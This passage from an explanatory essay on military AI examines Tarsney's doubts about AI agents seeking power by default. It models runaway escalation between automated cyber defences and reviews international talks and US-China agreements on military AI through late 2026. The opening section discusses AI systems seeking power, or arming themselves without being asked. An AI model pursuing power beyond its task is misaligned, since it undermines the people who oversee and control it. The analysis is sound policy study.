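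Christian Tarsney, in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), finds some truth in the idea that AI agents will seek power by default, but doubts that it predicts much. Without knowing an agent's goal, it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives it more power. A fleet is more useful for a blockade, for example, and a network of spies for a coup. Tarsney thinks the idea predicts more about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal.

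Turchin and Denkenberger describe agents of this kind, so Tarsney's conclusion weakens their argument less than Gallow's does. Neither conclusion is very reassuring about a system built to defeat an enemy. Its creators have made power over an opponent part of its task, so it can seek power without first working out that power is useful. The criticism does more to weaken the claim that a peaceful AI would arm itself without being asked.

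### Escalation at machine speed

Two automated systems could also start a war that neither state wants, by reacting to each other faster than people can intervene. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this with the "flash crash" of 2010, which some analysts blamed partly on computerised trading.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. According to a joint report by US regulators, an investment fund had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings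 by only about 200. The program used volume as a proxy for the market's ability to absorb sales, but volume rose while that ability fell. Economists still disagree about how much each cause contributed.

Automated cyber defences could fall into a similar loop. Suppose that Blue's system answers every attack with one g times as strong, and Red's does the same with a factor of h. After n rounds, an attack of strength 1 has grown to

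(gh)^n.

If g is 1.3 and h is 0.8, each round is 4 per cent stronger than the last, even though Red always answers with less force than it received. After 100 rounds, the attacks are about 50 times as strong. This takes less than two minutes at one round a second. At one round a day, it takes more than three months, and somebody would probably intervene. The exchange is unstable at either speed, but the faster one leaves people no time to change the settings.

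Neither state can tell from its own system whether the pair is stable, and neither will want to reveal its settings to the other. But if Blue lowers g to 1.2, the product falls to 0.96 and the exchange dies out, whatever Red intends. So in this model, unlike in the game about reviewing plans, a state can gain from a limit even if its rival refuses to adopt it.

A war could be more dangerous than a market crash because nobody has the authority to pause both armies, and the destruction can't be undone. In the 2010 flash crash, a futures exchange automatically stopped trading in one contract for five seconds, after which its price began to recover, and stock exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Crashes also tend to end because low prices attract buyers, whereas damage in a war may make both sides more determined.

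Other differences make an instant war less likely. Ships take days to move, and intercontinental missiles take about half an hour to arrive. A serious cyberattack often needs weeks of preparation against a particular network, and the defender may fix the weakness once the attacker has used it. An exchange lasting milliseconds would therefore mostly involve computer networks and jamming. It would have to set off slower weapons to become a larger war, and designers could place a limit at that step. For example, they could let a cyber defence block traffic on its own network at any speed but require a person's approval before it strikes anything outside.

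There is no public record of a war that began this way. Payne's simulated crises don't test the idea, because the models took turns and the speed of their replies had no effect.

### What international talks had achieved by December 2026

States could escape the prisoner's dilemma by agreeing to the same limits. They have tried this at the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, in the UN's talks on autonomous weapons, and in direct exchanges between the United States and China.

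The first REAIM summit, in The Hague in 2023, produced a general call for responsible use that both the United States and China endorsed. At the Seoul summit in 2024, about 60 states, including the United States, supported a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. None of these texts is legally binding. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters there that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, since they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. The change of government in Washington probably also explains some of the loss of support since Seoul.

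The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Anews, government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument for autonomous weapons before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, but not on whether it should be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, adds that Russia worked to drag out the negotiations.

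The conference ended on 21 November by giving the experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), although the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

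Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover software that plans campaigns, since the talks concern systems that select and attack targets themselves. States might accept strict rules for drones while software still chose the plan that the drones carried out.

The United States and China have made more visible progress, though mostly in agreeing to talk. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The US version of the agreement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to AI as "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* dated the next round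 to 27 November.

The incident channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that both governments would first have to make AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on which ones to report to each other. Huxiu notes that the governments hadn't settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. A channel between officials would be too slow to stop a two-minute exchange between cyber defences, but it could still help one government explain afterwards that an attack was an accident, before the other moved its ships.

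Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry said AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Neither government has published rules, so it is unclear whether one officer's approval of a whole operation would count as human involvement. The understanding is broader than the one Xi reached with Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

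The US and Chinese militaries are also talking more, though not specifically about AI. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. They are still working on a memorandum on preventing accidents.

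An agreement to keep humans involved would be easier to sustain if each side could see whether the other was complying. In the game at the start, a state that drops the review gains 4 while its rival keeps it. If the rival notices and drops its own review the next year, both lose 12 every year after that, so a state that expects to be caught has good reason to comply. But satellites that can count missile silos can't show how a state has set its software. Inspectors in a command centre might see an officer approve every strike without learning whether the officer had read the plan.
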